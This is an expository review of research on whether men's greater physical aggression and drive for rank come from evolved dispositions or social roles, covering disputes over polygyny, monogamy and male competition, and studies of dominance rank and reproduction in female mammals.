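| Trait | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that a random man outscores a random woman |
|---|---|---|
| Physical aggression | 0.33 to 0.84 | 59 to 72% |
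| Verbal aggression | 0.09 to 0.55 | 53 to 65% |
| Indirect aggression | −0.74 to 0.05 | 30 to 51% |
| Assertiveness | 0.5 | 64% |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56 to 64% |
| Desire to lead | 0.2 | 56% |

The figures for aggression come from Archer's 2004 meta-analysis, *Sex Differences in Aggression in Real-World Settings*. The ranges are wide because the size of the difference depends on whether researchers use self-reports, reports from peers or teachers, or observation. Men and boys were more physically aggressive at every age and in every culture with enough data. In *Direct and Indirect Aggression During Childhood and Adolescence*, Card, Stucky and colleagues (2008) combined 148 studies and found almost no sex difference in indirect aggression, which is harming people through, for example, gossip or exclusion, so its reputation as a female speciality is exaggerated.

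The estimate for assertiveness comes from Feingold's *Gender Differences in Personality* (1994). It is based mostly on self-reports, and the difference could be smaller now. Assertive people speak up and take charge, which can help them rise in a group, but people can also be assertive to avoid being pushed around.

Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between groups, which psychologists measure by asking whether people agree, for example, that some groups are inferior to others. Sidanius and Pratto reported in *Social Dominance* (1999) that men scored significantly higher than women in 39 of 45 samples from ten countries, and significantly lower in none. The direction of the difference is very consistent, although its size varies. But the scale doesn't measure personal ambition, since a man can want his nation to rule others and be content to take orders himself.

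Of these traits, the desire to lead is the closest to a drive for power, and it shows one of the smallest sex differences. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Gender Difference in Leadership Aspirations* (Netchaeva, Sheppard and Balushkina, 2022) found that American men wanted to lead slightly more than American women did. People may want to lead for the salary or to get something done, so even this small gap isn't purely a difference in desire for power.

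In a recent experiment described in AlphaGalileo's *Women compete just as hard as men for top jobs*, Angelovski, Brandts and Güth had people bid for better jobs without performing any task. Women competed as hard as men and won the jobs more often. Angelovski concludes that companies with few women at the top shouldn't blame a lack of ambition among women. One laboratory experiment can't establish that, because real top jobs also bring long hours and authority over other people, which men and women may value differently.

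## Do evolved dispositions or social roles explain the difference?

Men are on average more physically aggressive than women and slightly more eager to lead, but they could have inherited these tendencies, learned them or both. According to Eagly and Wood's *Nature Nurture Debates* (2013), most psychologists favoured explanations based on learning, norms and stereotypes until the late 1980s. Evolutionary psychologists then challenged that view, and its defenders responded by adding biology to their theory.

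### The two theories

Archer (2009), in *Does sexual selection explain human sex differences in aggression?*, applies the mating account to aggression. Because men had more to gain from fighting and less to lose, he expects the sex difference to grow with the danger involved. Men and women report about the same amount of anger, and the sex difference is larger for physical than for verbal aggression. In 20 studies covering nearly 14,000 same-sex killings, men committed 97% of them. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss applies similar reasoning beyond aggression. He expects psychological sex differences wherever ancestral men and women faced different problems of survival or reproduction.

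The main alternative to evolved dispositions is the biosocial theory of Wood and Eagly (2012), in *Biosocial Construction of Sex Differences and Similarities in Behavior*. It starts from physical differences between the sexes. In societies without birth control, a fertile woman has a child about every 3.7 years and nurses each one for 2.8 years. This is hard to combine with hunting large animals, ploughing or war, which involve danger, long absences or uninterrupted training. Men are also stronger, so they tend to do this work, while women tend to do work that fits with childcare.

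People infer men's and women's character from the roles they see them fill. If men fight the wars, people conclude that men are tough and raise boys to be tough. When those boys grow up, other people expect them to be tough, and they have also come to see themselves that way. Hormones also contribute, since a man's testosterone can rise as he prepares for a contest.

The theory explains men's greater power in a similar way. Men and women were probably fairly equal in most early foraging societies. Herding, intensive farming, trade and organised warfare later created positions that brought wealth and authority but that women with infants could rarely take. According to *Social Role Theory of Sex Differences and Similarities*, some societies have no gender hierarchy, but wherever one exists, it favours men.

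Both sides accept that men's and women's bodies evolved differently, that hormones affect behaviour and that culture matters. Archer thinks social roles are particularly important for explaining why violence between partners varies so much across countries. Wood and Eagly accept that boys are more physically active than girls from infancy. The two sides disagree over whether selection also gave the average man a stronger inclination to fight than the average woman. Archer thinks it did, whereas Wood and Eagly think that both sexes inherited a flexible psychology and that most of the difference comes from the work they do.

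In a commentary on Archer's review, Aaron Sell asked why selection would have made men bigger and stronger if they had fought no more often than women. Eagly and Wood reply that the difference in body size is small for a primate, and that primates with differences this small have many kinds of mating system. This is a fair point about body size, but the difference in upper-body muscle is much larger. Steven Gaulin, in another commentary, puts it at about three standard deviations, so that 99.9% of women have less than the average man. Hunting might explain some of this difference, but men would then have specialised in hunting before they became so much stronger, whereas the biosocial theory uses their strength to explain why they specialised.

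### What would separate them?

| Test | If dispositions evolved | If roles create the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Small children | Boys are more aggressive early on | The gap depends on what adults encourage at each age |
| Girls with high androgens before birth | More aggressive than other girls | No difference, unless people treat them differently |
| Women take up men's work | Little change in dangerous aggression | The gap narrows |
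| A history of plough farming | No particular effect | Less equal norms |
| Richer and more equal countries | No clear prediction | Smaller gaps |

### Small children

The sex difference in aggression is already substantial in early childhood and doesn't grow throughout childhood, whereas one might expect it to start small and grow if boys learn to be aggressive. In four small observational studies of children aged two to four, boys scored 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations higher than girls, although the highest figure was for grabbing another child's toy. A review of five studies of toddlers had concluded that there was no sex difference, but when Archer and a colleague combined the same five, boys scored 0.44 standard deviations higher. In another study, mothers already described boys as more aggressive at 17 months, and the gap was no larger at 29 months. Mothers' expectations may influence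 how they see their sons, so the observational studies are better evidence.

Physical aggression in both sexes peaks between about ages two and four and then declines, even though older children see more violence in the media and in their neighbourhoods, so children seem to spend most of childhood learning to restrain it.

Eagly and Wood object that their theory never predicted that the sex difference in aggression would grow steadily with age. Adults encourage boys to be aggressive in sport and punish them for it in class, so the theory makes no prediction about age without a close study of these pressures. The lack of a steadily growing gap therefore doesn't count against the theory, but the theory also doesn't explain why boys are more aggressive than girls before age two. Behme, in *Does sexual selection explain why human aggression peaks in early childhood?* (2009), suggests that selection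 may have favoured the ability to curb aggression. This would fit the finding that girls develop self-control earlier than boys.

The early gap is good evidence that something besides years of learning makes boys more aggressive. It is weaker evidence that competition over mates explains the difference, since toddlers don't compete for mates. Archer's theory also allows for a second increase when young men start competing seriously, and the gap in self-reported physical aggression is indeed largest between ages 18 and 30.

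### Girls with high androgens before birth

Congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) is a genetic condition in which the adrenal glands produce too much of the hormones called androgens, which include testosterone, starting before birth. Girls with CAH therefore provide the closest natural equivalent to an experiment on the effects of androgens in the womb.

*Prenatal androgen exposure and children's aggressive behavior and activity level* compared 43 girls with CAH, aged 4 to 11, with 41 unaffected female relatives. The girls with CAH scored 0.69 standard deviations higher on aggression, so a randomly chosen girl with CAH would outscore an unaffected girl about 69% of the time. But the unaffected boys were not significantly more aggressive than the unaffected girls, so the sample did not clearly show the sex difference that androgens are supposed to explain. The researchers also measured testosterone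 in the amniotic fluid around 92 other children before birth, and it did not predict their aggression at ages 3 to 5. The researchers suspect that testosterone levels differ too little among children of the same sex for this to be a good test.

Other studies are consistent with the CAH result. Berenbaum, Duck and Bryk report in *Behavioral effects of prenatal versus postnatal androgen excess in children* that girls with CAH are more likely than their sisters to respond aggressively when provoked. According to *Early androgen exposure and human gender development*, two independent research groups have found more physical aggression in females with CAH, and the earlier studies that found no increase in fighting were small and used weak measures.

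Dominance may be different. *Congenital adrenal hyperplasia I* describes interviews with patients aged 11 to 41 and their mothers. The patients were more masculine than their sisters in their overall interests and behaviour, but not in assertiveness or dominance, which the researchers hadn't expected. This is only one study and relied partly on memories of childhood, but it is the most direct evidence here on the desire for rank.

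Wood and Eagly point out that CAH also affects the body. Some girls are born with masculinised genitals and have major medical treatment, and their families may treat them differently as a result. Androgens could also work indirectly. *Evidence and Implications From a Natural Experiment of Prenatal Androgen Effects* finds that prenatal androgens most strongly affect interests and activities, and a girl who prefers boys' games may learn to fight by playing them. In that case a biological difference would start the process, but much of what followed would come from social experience.

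### When women's roles change

Social roles can change much faster than genes. A meta-analysis by the psychologist Jean Twenge tracked North American women's scores on assertiveness and dominance questionnaires from 1931 to 1993. The scores rose until 1945, fell until 1967 as women's position at work weakened, and then rose again, while men's scores hardly changed. Archer reports that men were 0.40 standard deviations more assertive than women in 1968, but women were very slightly ahead by 1993. The fall after 1945 is especially informative because a steady trend, such as rising education, would not explain it.

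The 1993 figure is hard to reconcile with the gap of half a standard deviation that Feingold reported a year later. The two analyses probably drew on different questionnaires and samples, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. Women may also have become more willing to call themselves assertive, but the sex difference shrank in behaviour too. Wood and Eagly cite a meta-analysis in which men's tendency to emerge as leaders of groups without an appointed leader declined over time. They cite another in which women came to value power, prestige and leadership in a job much as men did.

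Physical aggression has changed less than assertiveness. Meta-analyses of behavioural measures found no trend over time. The gap in violent crime has narrowed in the United States, but men still commit far more of it. This is roughly what one would expect if social roles strongly affect assertiveness while an evolved difference in readiness to take physical risks affects violence.

Women can fight when their role requires it. The West African kingdom of Dahomey, short of men after constant wars, trained women as soldiers and forbade them to have sex with men. These women fought with distinction in the 18th and 19th centuries. But such cases are rare, and they are weak evidence of what the average woman is inclined to do.

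Lightdale and Prentice tested roles more directly. They had people play a video game in which they dropped bombs on an opponent who had provoked them. Men were more aggressive by 0.92 standard deviations when the players knew each other and could be identified, but women were more aggressive by 0.41 when the players were anonymous. Eagly and Wood conclude that women hold back when others are watching because they know what people expect of a woman. Archer replies that anonymity also removes the risk of retaliation, which, according to his theory, women fear more than men do. But the game's bombs injure nobody even when the players know each other, so the role explanation seems somewhat better here.

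### The plough

Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe and is harder to combine with looking after small children. If the biosocial theory is right, societies that farmed with ploughs should have developed less equal ideas about men and women. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) and found that people descended from plough-using societies hold less equal views today, and that fewer of the women have paid jobs, run firms or sit in parliament. The pattern also appeared among immigrants' children, who grew up under the same laws and in the same economy as their neighbours.

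This strongly supports one part of the theory, the step from the division of labour to beliefs about gender. It fits poorly with another part, because beliefs that outlast the plough by generations can't simply reflect the work people now see men and women doing. The study also doesn't measure whether anyone wants power. Women may stay out of parliament because they don't want to be there or because voters and husbands oppose it, and an evolved difference in risk taking could exist in both plough and hoe societies.

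### Larger differences in richer, more equal countries

The best-known evidence against role theory comes from Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*. They used a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to take risks, return favours and punish unfairness. They tested two hypotheses. If roles create sex differences, the differences should shrink as countries become richer and more equal. The differences should grow if people in poor countries are too constrained by need to follow their own preferences.

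Scientific American's *When Times Are Good, the Gender Gap Grows* reports that men and women were more alike in the poorest group of countries than in the richest on all six measures. Researchers call this the gender-equality paradox. *Gender differences in competitiveness and fear of failure* found a similar pattern for competitiveness. Schoolboys rated themselves 0.18 standard deviations more competitive than schoolgirls did on average, and the gap was larger in more equal countries.

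People who are free to do as they like may still act on learned preferences, so the paradox doesn't show that the differences are innate and emerge with freedom, as some researchers thought. Archer's version of the evolutionary theory predicts that men compete more dangerously where resources are scarce. That would make the sex difference in aggression larger in poor countries, contrary to the paradox.

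The gender-equality paradox also does not hold for every trait. Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, reviewed 54 articles and reanalysed 27 large studies and meta-analyses. In countries with better living conditions, sex differences in personality, verbal ability, memory for events and negative emotions were larger, while those in mathematics, sexual behaviour and partner preferences were smaller. Economic measures such as GDP predicted the size of the differences best, so wealth may matter more than equality.

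Wood and Eagly suspect that many of the larger gaps come from the way people rate themselves. In a segregated society, men and women asked whether they are aggressive may each compare themselves with their own sex and answer "about average". Where the sexes mix freely, people compare themselves with everyone, and the difference appears. Measures that use the same standard everywhere, such as mathematics tests or counts of violent acts, usually show smaller gaps in more equal countries. This objection applies directly to the schoolchildren's ratings of their own competitiveness. It applies less well to Falk and Hermle's survey, in which people also said what they would do with specific sums of money. It also can't explain the trend in assertiveness, because more mixing should have made that gap look larger over time, but it shrank.

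Another problem is that a questionnaire may work better in some countries than in others. If half of the variation in people's answers is random, a true gap of 0.40 standard deviations will look like 0.28. Psychologists developed many of these measures in Protestant and Germanic-speaking countries, which also tend to be rich and equal. *Simpson's Gender-Equality Paradox* reanalysed several of the studies and found that the gaps were more closely related to cultural region and data quality than to gender equality.

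Ilmarinen and Lönnqvist, in *Deconstructing the gender equality paradox*, object to studying the gap by itself. Suppose men score 5 and women 4 on some trait in an unequal country. The gap could double in an equal country because men score 6, because women score 3, or because men score 8 and women 6. Each would need a different explanation. When they analysed men and women separately in Falk and Hermle's data, only three of the 12 relationships with equality held up, according to the University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox*. In more equal countries, men were less altruistic and both sexes were more patient. PsyPost's *New study challenges the gender equality paradox* adds that the gap in patience widened slightly because men changed more.

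"Refuting" is too strong a word. Anything that shifts both sexes' answers in one country, such as an odd translation, obscures the separate trends for men and women but cancels out when the two are compared. The gap between the sexes can therefore grow measurably with gender equality even when neither trend is clear. The paradox probably exists in these data, but it is poor evidence about where sex differences come from. Also, none of the six preferences Falk and Hermle studied is a desire for power.

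### How much does each explain?

Nobody has worked out how much of the sex difference in dominance is evolved and how much is social. No single split would apply everywhere, because the social share depends on how much men's and women's roles differ. But the evidence supports different answers for different traits.

An evolved disposition probably explains a substantial part of the difference in physical aggression. The gap appears before age two and has persisted through decades of change in women's lives, and girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) are more aggressive than other girls. Social roles and circumstances still strongly affect how often people act on that disposition.

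Social roles probably explain most of the sex difference in assertiveness and the wish to lead. The gap in assertiveness seems to have largely closed within 25 years in one part of the world, and the one study of congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH) that measured dominance found no effect. Roles matter even more for who holds power. Among the Khasi, for example, women compete readily for money, but men hold political office.

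This supports the mating account less than Archer's case for sexual selection might suggest. The sex difference that most plausibly evolved is in willingness to risk injury, and part of it may be women's greater caution rather than greater ambition in men. People who want a position equally can still differ in whether they would fight for it.

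## Does monogamous marriage reduce competition among men?

Even if men inherited a greater readiness than women to risk injury, they should take that risk more often when they have more to win. Many societies have limited what a man can win by forbidding men to have more than one wife at a time. If men fight for rank because rank brings wives, this rule should make them fight less.

The best-known argument that monogamous marriage reduces competition among men is in *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012). About 85% of the societies that anthropologists have described allow a man to have several wives. Most rich countries forbid it, although gaps in wealth are larger than ever and the men who could afford many wives often have the most influence over the law. Some of the bans are recent, such as those in Japan (1880), China (1953), India (1955) and Nepal (1963).

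Henrich and colleagues think monogamy spread because it benefits whole societies. Polygyny leaves poorer men without wives, and since these men have little to lose, they take more risks and commit more crime. A society that limits every man to one wife has fewer unmarried men. Its rich men can't marry more wives, so they invest in their children and businesses instead. The society becomes safer and richer, and others copy it or lose out to it. Henrich and colleagues call this process cultural group selection.

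### Twenty men and twenty women

To show how polygyny creates bachelors, Henrich and colleagues imagine 20 men and 20 women. The 12 highest-ranking men marry one woman each. The top five then take a second wife, the top two a third and the top man a fourth. All 20 women are now married, and the other eight men, or 40%, have nobody to marry. Seven of the 12 husbands have only one wife, so many men can remain unmarried even where most husbands are monogamous.

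The result changes if there are more brides than grooms. Husbands are usually older than their wives, and in a growing population younger age groups are larger. If births rise by 2% a year and men marry women ten years younger, there are about 1.02¹⁰ = 1.22 women for each man, or 24 for every 20 men. This ignores deaths and the slight excess of boys at birth.

| Women for 20 men | Who takes extra wives | Men left unmarried |
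|---|---|---|
| 20 | Top five men, eight extra wives in all | 8 |
| 24 | Top five men, eight extra wives in all | 4 |
| 24 | Top four men, one extra wife each | 0 |

Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, built a fuller model that includes death rates. They assumed that polygynous men have 2.5 wives on average, so each uses up 1.5 women beyond his own share. They then calculated how many men could be polygynous while every other man of the same age still found a wife:

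- Share of men who can be polygynous = (women per man − 1) ÷ 1.5

In a population that isn't growing, where spouses are the same age and life expectancy is 45 for men and 50 for women, there are 1.011 women per man at age 25. Fewer than 1% of men can then be polygynous without leaving other men single. With 2% growth, a ten-year age gap between spouses and a life expectancy of 66 for both sexes, that share is 12% for 45-year-old men. It is 52% if life expectancy is instead 30 for men and 38 for women.

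That last figure is so high partly because many men die before 45. If some of them died in raids or fights over status, a lack of bachelors wouldn't mean that men weren't competing.

The conditions that supply extra brides, a wide age gap at first marriage and high fertility, are common where polygyny is common. In Henrich and colleagues' own figures, in countries where more than a tenth of married men have several wives, men were on average 6.4 years older than women at first marriage, and women had 6.8 children. In comparable monogamous countries, the gap was 2.8 years and women had 4.6 children.

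A large age gap between spouses still makes young men wait to marry. If women marry at 20 and men at 30, every man may eventually find a wife, but all the men in their twenties are single, and men of about that age are the most violent.

### Unmarried men in the census

Gaddy and colleagues then tested whether polygyny leaves more young men unmarried, using 84 million records from 74 censuses taken in 30 countries between 1969 and 2016. Within each country, they compared each district's rate of polygyny with its share of men in their twenties who had never married. In 34 censuses, the more polygynous districts had significantly fewer unmarried young men. They had significantly more in only six, and the other 34 censuses showed no clear association. The researchers repeated the analysis in more than 116,000 ways, and negative associations outnumbered positive ones in all but 28.

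Local surpluses of women explained little of the negative association. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that polygynous communities put more pressure on everyone to marry. If so, the association isn't evidence that polygyny helps men find wives, because a strong preference for marriage could hide a shortage of brides.

Both sides use the 19th-century Mormons as a test case. Henrich and colleagues cite records of 90 Mormon husbands who had 183 wives between them, and infer that roughly 93 other men had none. That inference assumes equal numbers of men and women. In the 1880 census, Gaddy and colleagues found that the 24 counties with Mormon polygyny had a smaller share of unmarried men in their twenties than other counties in the West, the Midwest or the Northeast, though a larger share than the South. Single men had moved to the rest of the West in large numbers, so the comparison with that region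 is a weak test. But 19 of the 24 counties also had fewer unmarried men than the average for counties with a similar ratio of men to women.

Henrich and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in data from 157 countries, where more polygyny went with more unmarried men. However, they counted all men aged 15 and over. Polygynous countries tend to have high birth rates and therefore young populations, so more of these men are teenagers. They adjusted for wealth, inequality and several other differences between countries, but not for age. Gaddy and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it covers men of similar ages within the same country.

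### Does polygyny only delay marriage?

Deng (2026), in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, argues that Gaddy and colleagues' census analysis missed a real effect. A man with five wives leaves fewer women for others than a man with two, but the analysis counted both simply as polygynists. Many African co-wives also live in separate dwellings, so a census can miss that they share a husband. Deng therefore divided the number of married women in each district by the number of married men.

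Districts with more wives per husband usually had more unmarried men in their twenties. When Deng combined the censuses, the association was strongest at ages 20 to 24 and almost disappeared by ages 40 to 49. Polygyny therefore seems to make men marry later without keeping them single for life.

Wives per husband is also an imperfect measure. If 20 husbands leave a district with 100 married couples and 50 single men to work in a city, the number of wives per remaining husband rises from 1 to 1.25, and the share of single men rises from 33% to 38%, although nobody has a second wife. Deng's adjustment for the ratio of men to women should remove some of this error. Deng also adjusted for schooling and population density.

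In *Reply to Deng*, Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2026) object to two of these adjustments. If polygyny leads young men to move away, it changes the sex ratio, and holding the ratio constant hides that effect.

Adjusting for schooling can create a spurious association between polygyny and bachelorhood. Suppose polygyny reduces schooling, while staying single lets men study for longer. If two districts have the same average schooling but one is more polygynous, something must have offset the loss of schooling there, possibly a larger number of single men. Polygyny and bachelorhood would then appear to go together even if neither affected the other.

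The two sides also disagree about what Deng's unadjusted figures show. Deng describes most of the associations as positive, but Gaddy and colleagues say the figures reproduce their own results. They argue more broadly that polygyny is a poor predictor of how many men are unmarried, whatever effect it might have with everything else held constant.

That is a good reason not to assume that polygynous districts are full of bachelors. But a raw correlation can't show how banning polygyny would affect a society that kept its other customs. Gaddy and colleagues' own model makes some delay in marriage likely, because much of the supply of extra brides comes from men marrying later than women. Deng's conclusion that polygyny delays marriage is therefore plausible, although the size of the delay is uncertain.

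### From single men to crime and war

Marriage seems to restrain the men who marry. The evidence includes the homicide records from Canada and Detroit, as well as studies that follow the same men over time. One such study, cited by Henrich and colleagues, followed former pupils of a Massachusetts reform school from age 17 to 70. The men were 35% less likely to commit a crime while married than while unmarried. Marriage may not have caused the whole difference, because men may marry when they are already settling down.

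In a study of prison inmates in Nebraska, living with a wife roughly halved a man's chance of offending, but living with a girlfriend didn't reduce it. This is harder to reconcile with the mating account, because if men offended mainly because they lacked a mate, living with a girlfriend should have reduced offending too.

An effect on individual men may not produce an effect on a whole society. Henrich and colleagues rely partly on research from China, where the one-child policy reached different provinces at different times. Each rise of 0.01 in the number of males per female was associated with a 3% rise in crime. This is fairly good evidence that a surplus of men increases crime, but banning polygyny doesn't change the number of men. Gaddy and colleagues add that China has fewer lifelong bachelors than its neighbours despite its missing women, because its marriage norms are so strong.

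The Kuria of Tanzania provide a more direct example. When a daughter marries, her family receives cattle, which can help pay for a son's wife. Young men without sisters are much more likely to raid cattle, which they consider necessary to marry. The high price of a wife is the immediate cause, but married men seeking another wife probably help keep it high.

Political scientists have also linked polygyny to civil war, to fighting between groups in rural Africa and to the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Gaddy and colleagues criticise this research for measuring polygyny crudely and failing to rule out other explanations. Remote areas may have more polygyny because monogamous norms haven't reached them, and more fighting because the state is weak there. Inequality could also encourage both. War might cause polygyny, since it kills men and leaves a surplus of women.

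Gaddy and colleagues also doubt that a delay in marriage would lead to war. If men in polygynous communities normally marry between 25 and 30, it isn't obvious that they would join Boko Haram while they wait. A delay could still have a smaller effect on ordinary violence, but young men are the most violent group in monogamous countries too, so a longer wait could explain only part of their violence.

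Polygyny needn't weaken a society, even if it produces restless young men. Henrich and colleagues accept that groups that live by raiding may benefit from having many unmarried men eager to fight. They expect monogamy to be an advantage mainly for complex societies with trade, standing armies and skilled occupations.

### Land and heirs

Gabriel Šaffa, Pavel Duda and two colleagues compared this theory with a rival explanation based on inheritance. Suppose a farmer has 40 hectares, and each son needs at least 10 to support a family. If the farmer has one wife and three sons, each son inherits about 13 hectares and can marry. If he has three wives and nine sons, each inherits fewer than five hectares and none can marry. Even a rich man may therefore have more grandchildren if he has only one wife. This would explain why powerful men accepted monogamy, even if it didn't benefit society as a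 whole.

*Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies*, from the University of South Bohemia, reports an analysis of nearly 200 societies, from hunter-gatherers to historical states, that accounted for shared ancestry between cultures. Monogamy was closely associated with private ownership of farmland and with conditions that make land scarce. It was not reliably associated with less violence or more cooperation in complex societies, where Henrich and colleagues' theory predicts the greatest benefits. Ethnographic records measure violence only roughly, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the inheritance explanation fit the same records much better.

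Inequality can also reduce polygyny if it leaves only a few men rich enough for several wives. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* (Ross, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary societies. In the more unequal one, 5% of men are 35 times as rich as the rest, and 35% of wives share a husband. In the more equal one, 45% of men are five times as rich as the rest, and 45% of wives share a husband. The very rich men don't marry enough wives to offset their small number, because each additional wife adds fewer children than the last. Data from 29 real populations showed such diminishing returns in almost all of them.

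These explanations concern how monogamy began. Group benefits could still have helped it spread, and Ross and colleagues suggest that monogamy might first have suited individual families and then given their societies an advantage. But the historical evidence fits poorly with the idea that competition between complex states created monogamy. *Reconstructing the History of Marriage Strategies in Indo-European—Speaking Societies* (Fortunato, 2011) found evidence of monogamy among speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of Greek and Latin, long before classical Greece and Rome. Monogamy also arose repeatedly outside the Indo-European world, as Duda notes in *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability* (University of South Bohemia).

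The recent bans on polygyny are better candidates for cultural group selection, because Henrich and colleagues describe them as attempts to emulate the West. But a country can copy a custom from a richer country even if the custom did not help make that country rich.

### From wives to wealth

The link between marriage and a man's own offending is therefore the strongest part of Henrich and colleagues' argument. Polygyny probably delays marriage for some young men but seldom keeps large numbers single for life. There is only weak evidence that monogamy makes whole societies less violent or that it spread for that reason.

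Henrich and colleagues also have more direct evidence on competition among men. As the American government suppressed Mormon polygyny, the ratio of men's opportunity for sexual selection to women's roughly halved, from 2.4 in 1830 to 1.17 late in the century. They describe this change as more than eightfold, but that counts only the part of the ratio above 1, which fell from 1.4 to 0.17. In a sample of 18 societies, the ratio was lower in the six with normative monogamy. However, a lower ratio can also reflect more unequal reproduction among women. In the later comparison of 90 societies, men's reproductive skew barely differed between marriage systems.

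Normative monogamy limits the largest prize. In the example with 20 men, the top man has four wives under polygyny and one under monogamy. Smaller differences between prizes can make competition less dangerous. Henrich and colleagues cite research showing that car races with more unequal prizes have more accidents. Limiting each man to one wife could similarly make men take fewer risks, even if they wanted rank as much as before.

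Under monogamous marriage, a man can still gain mates by outcompeting other men. Ross and colleagues found that men who married more often had more children in almost every population they studied, including those where men had only one wife at a time. Men who divorced typically married a younger woman next. Marriage rules may also do little to restrict sex outside marriage. Ancient Rome imposed monogamous marriage but permitted men to visit brothels, according to *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*.

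Monogamy also doesn't guarantee every man a wife. Henrich and colleagues note that many adults in 19th-century Europe never married, although they also write that nobody is shut out under monogamy. In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) studied 352 societies and found lifelong religious celibacy mainly in monogamous ones with heritable wealth. They suggest that parents send one son to a monastery so that his brothers inherit more. In parts of medieval and early modern Europe where land was scarce, surplus sons went into the clergy or the army. If the researchers are right, monogamy can shift part of the competition from suitors to brothers competing for an inheritance, though they didn't measure sibling rivalry directly.

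Shifting men's competition from wives to wealth may still do some good. In an economic model that Henrich and colleagues describe, men who can't acquire more wives or receive payments for their daughters save and invest more, and output per person rises. A new workshop can benefit other men as well as its owner, whereas a man who takes a second wife may leave another man without one. Competition for land is less productive, because one family may gain a field at another's expense.

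Normative monogamy therefore probably reduces men's desire to win less than it reduces what they can gain by winning, although none of these studies measured that desire. Men in monogamous countries still compete for wealth and office, as one would expect if they inherited a desire for rank, whether rank brought their ancestors mates or land.

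## What do females compete for?

Studies of marriage can't easily show whether men's desire for rank came from competition for mates, because men who won wives often won land and safety too. Females provide a better test because, outside species such as jacanas, they seldom have trouble finding a mate. If a female fights for rank, she is usually competing for food, safety, helpers or somewhere to breed. A strong drive for rank in such females would support the idea that the drive came from competition for resources rather than mates.

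### Does rank help females reproduce?

*The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2022) combined 444 estimates from 187 studies of 86 species. Higher-ranking females generally reproduced more successfully. The average effect size was between 0.22 and 0.30, depending on the statistical method. These values nearly equal the corresponding correlations, so rank was associated with about 5 to 8% of the variation in reproduction.

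The effect was much larger in cooperative breeders such as meerkats, where one female does most of the breeding. It averaged 0.58 in these species, or about 27% of the variation. In groups where several females breed, such as those of baboons and spotted hyenas, it averaged 0.25. The benefits also depended on which part of reproduction the researchers measured:

| Measure | Effect of rank (95% margin of error) | Number of estimates |
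|---|---|---|
| Age at first conception | 0.32 to 0.43 | 23 |
| Lifetime reproductive success | 0.27 to 0.40 | 34 |
| Time between births | 0.25 to 0.37 | 46 |
| Number of young produced | 0.21 to 0.33 | 198 |
| Female's own survival | 0.18 to 0.31 | 30 |
| Survival of her young | 0.14 to 0.25 | 113 |

High-ranking females seem to gain more from starting early and breeding quickly than from keeping themselves or their young alive.

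The true average is probably somewhat lower than these figures. Statistically significant results were about four times as likely to appear in the literature as clearly non-significant ones, and effects tended to be larger in small studies. But the average stayed above zero even in the largest samples. More than half of the estimates came from primates, especially macaques and baboons.

Rank doesn't help females in every species. In the marmots described in *Social control is associated with increased reproductive skew in a wild mammal*, a female's own rank did not predict her reproductive success, although groups with more despotic hierarchies shared reproduction less equally.

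The way researchers measure rank matters too. White, Höner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric*, compared two measures in spotted hyenas. Ordinal rank is an animal's place in the order, while standardised rank adjusts that place for group size. A female ranked third is near the top of a clan of 50 but in the middle of a clan of five. Ordinal rank should predict her success better if it depends on how many others eat before her, and standardised rank should predict it better if it depends on the share of the clan that can dominate her.

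### Food, harassment and permission to breed

High-ranking female chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania reproduce faster and keep a steadier weight, which *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* attributes to their use of core areas with more food. Their young also survive better and their daughters mature sooner, according to *Signature Patterns of MHC Diversity in Three Gombe Communities of Wild Chimpanzees*. Food also seems important to female mountain gorillas. Most aggression between them is over food, and *Dominance rank but not body size influences female reproductive success* reports that higher-ranking females have shorter intervals between births.

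Female baboons can also interfere directly with one another's reproduction. *Cycle length flexibility* describes aggression between female chacma baboons in Namibia that is frequent enough to suppress reproduction. High-ranking females have fewer other females to fear.

In meerkats and other cooperative breeders, females compete for the chance to breed. The dominant female suppresses reproduction in her subordinates, who rarely fight among themselves until her position becomes vacant. The winner can then breed and gains a group of helpers. An extra mating would not have given her either benefit.

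Shivani and colleagues expected rank to matter more where food was scarce or easy to guard, but they found no association between rank's effects and harsh climates. Rank seemed to matter more in carnivores, but that difference disappeared once they accounted for how closely the species were related. Rank's effects were larger in denser populations. Control over who breeds may therefore matter more than food shortages, though climate is a crude measure of how much food a particular group has.

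### Do females strive for rank?

Higher fertility among high-ranking females doesn't prove that females evolved a desire for rank. Where size or body condition determines rank, being well fed may make a female both dominant and fertile, even if rank itself gives her no benefit.

Inherited rank largely avoids this problem. *Glucocorticoid exposure predicts survival in female baboons* explains that among the baboons of Amboseli in Kenya, a daughter usually ranks just below her mother and above her older sisters. But a female born to her rank also has less to gain by striving for a better one, though she may still have to defend her position and her daughters'. The species that give the best evidence that rank itself helps females are therefore not the best ones in which to look for females trying to raise their rank.

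*Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* found that male chimpanzees at Gombe gained and lost rank by challenging one another, while females mostly waited. Successful challenges between females were rare and never led to lasting reversals. This fits the mating account's prediction that males strive harder for rank. However, waiting is also a sensible strategy for a female who wants rank, if challenging an older female is dangerous and outliving her is not. Observers therefore can't easily tell whether a waiting female wants higher rank.

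### When females beat males

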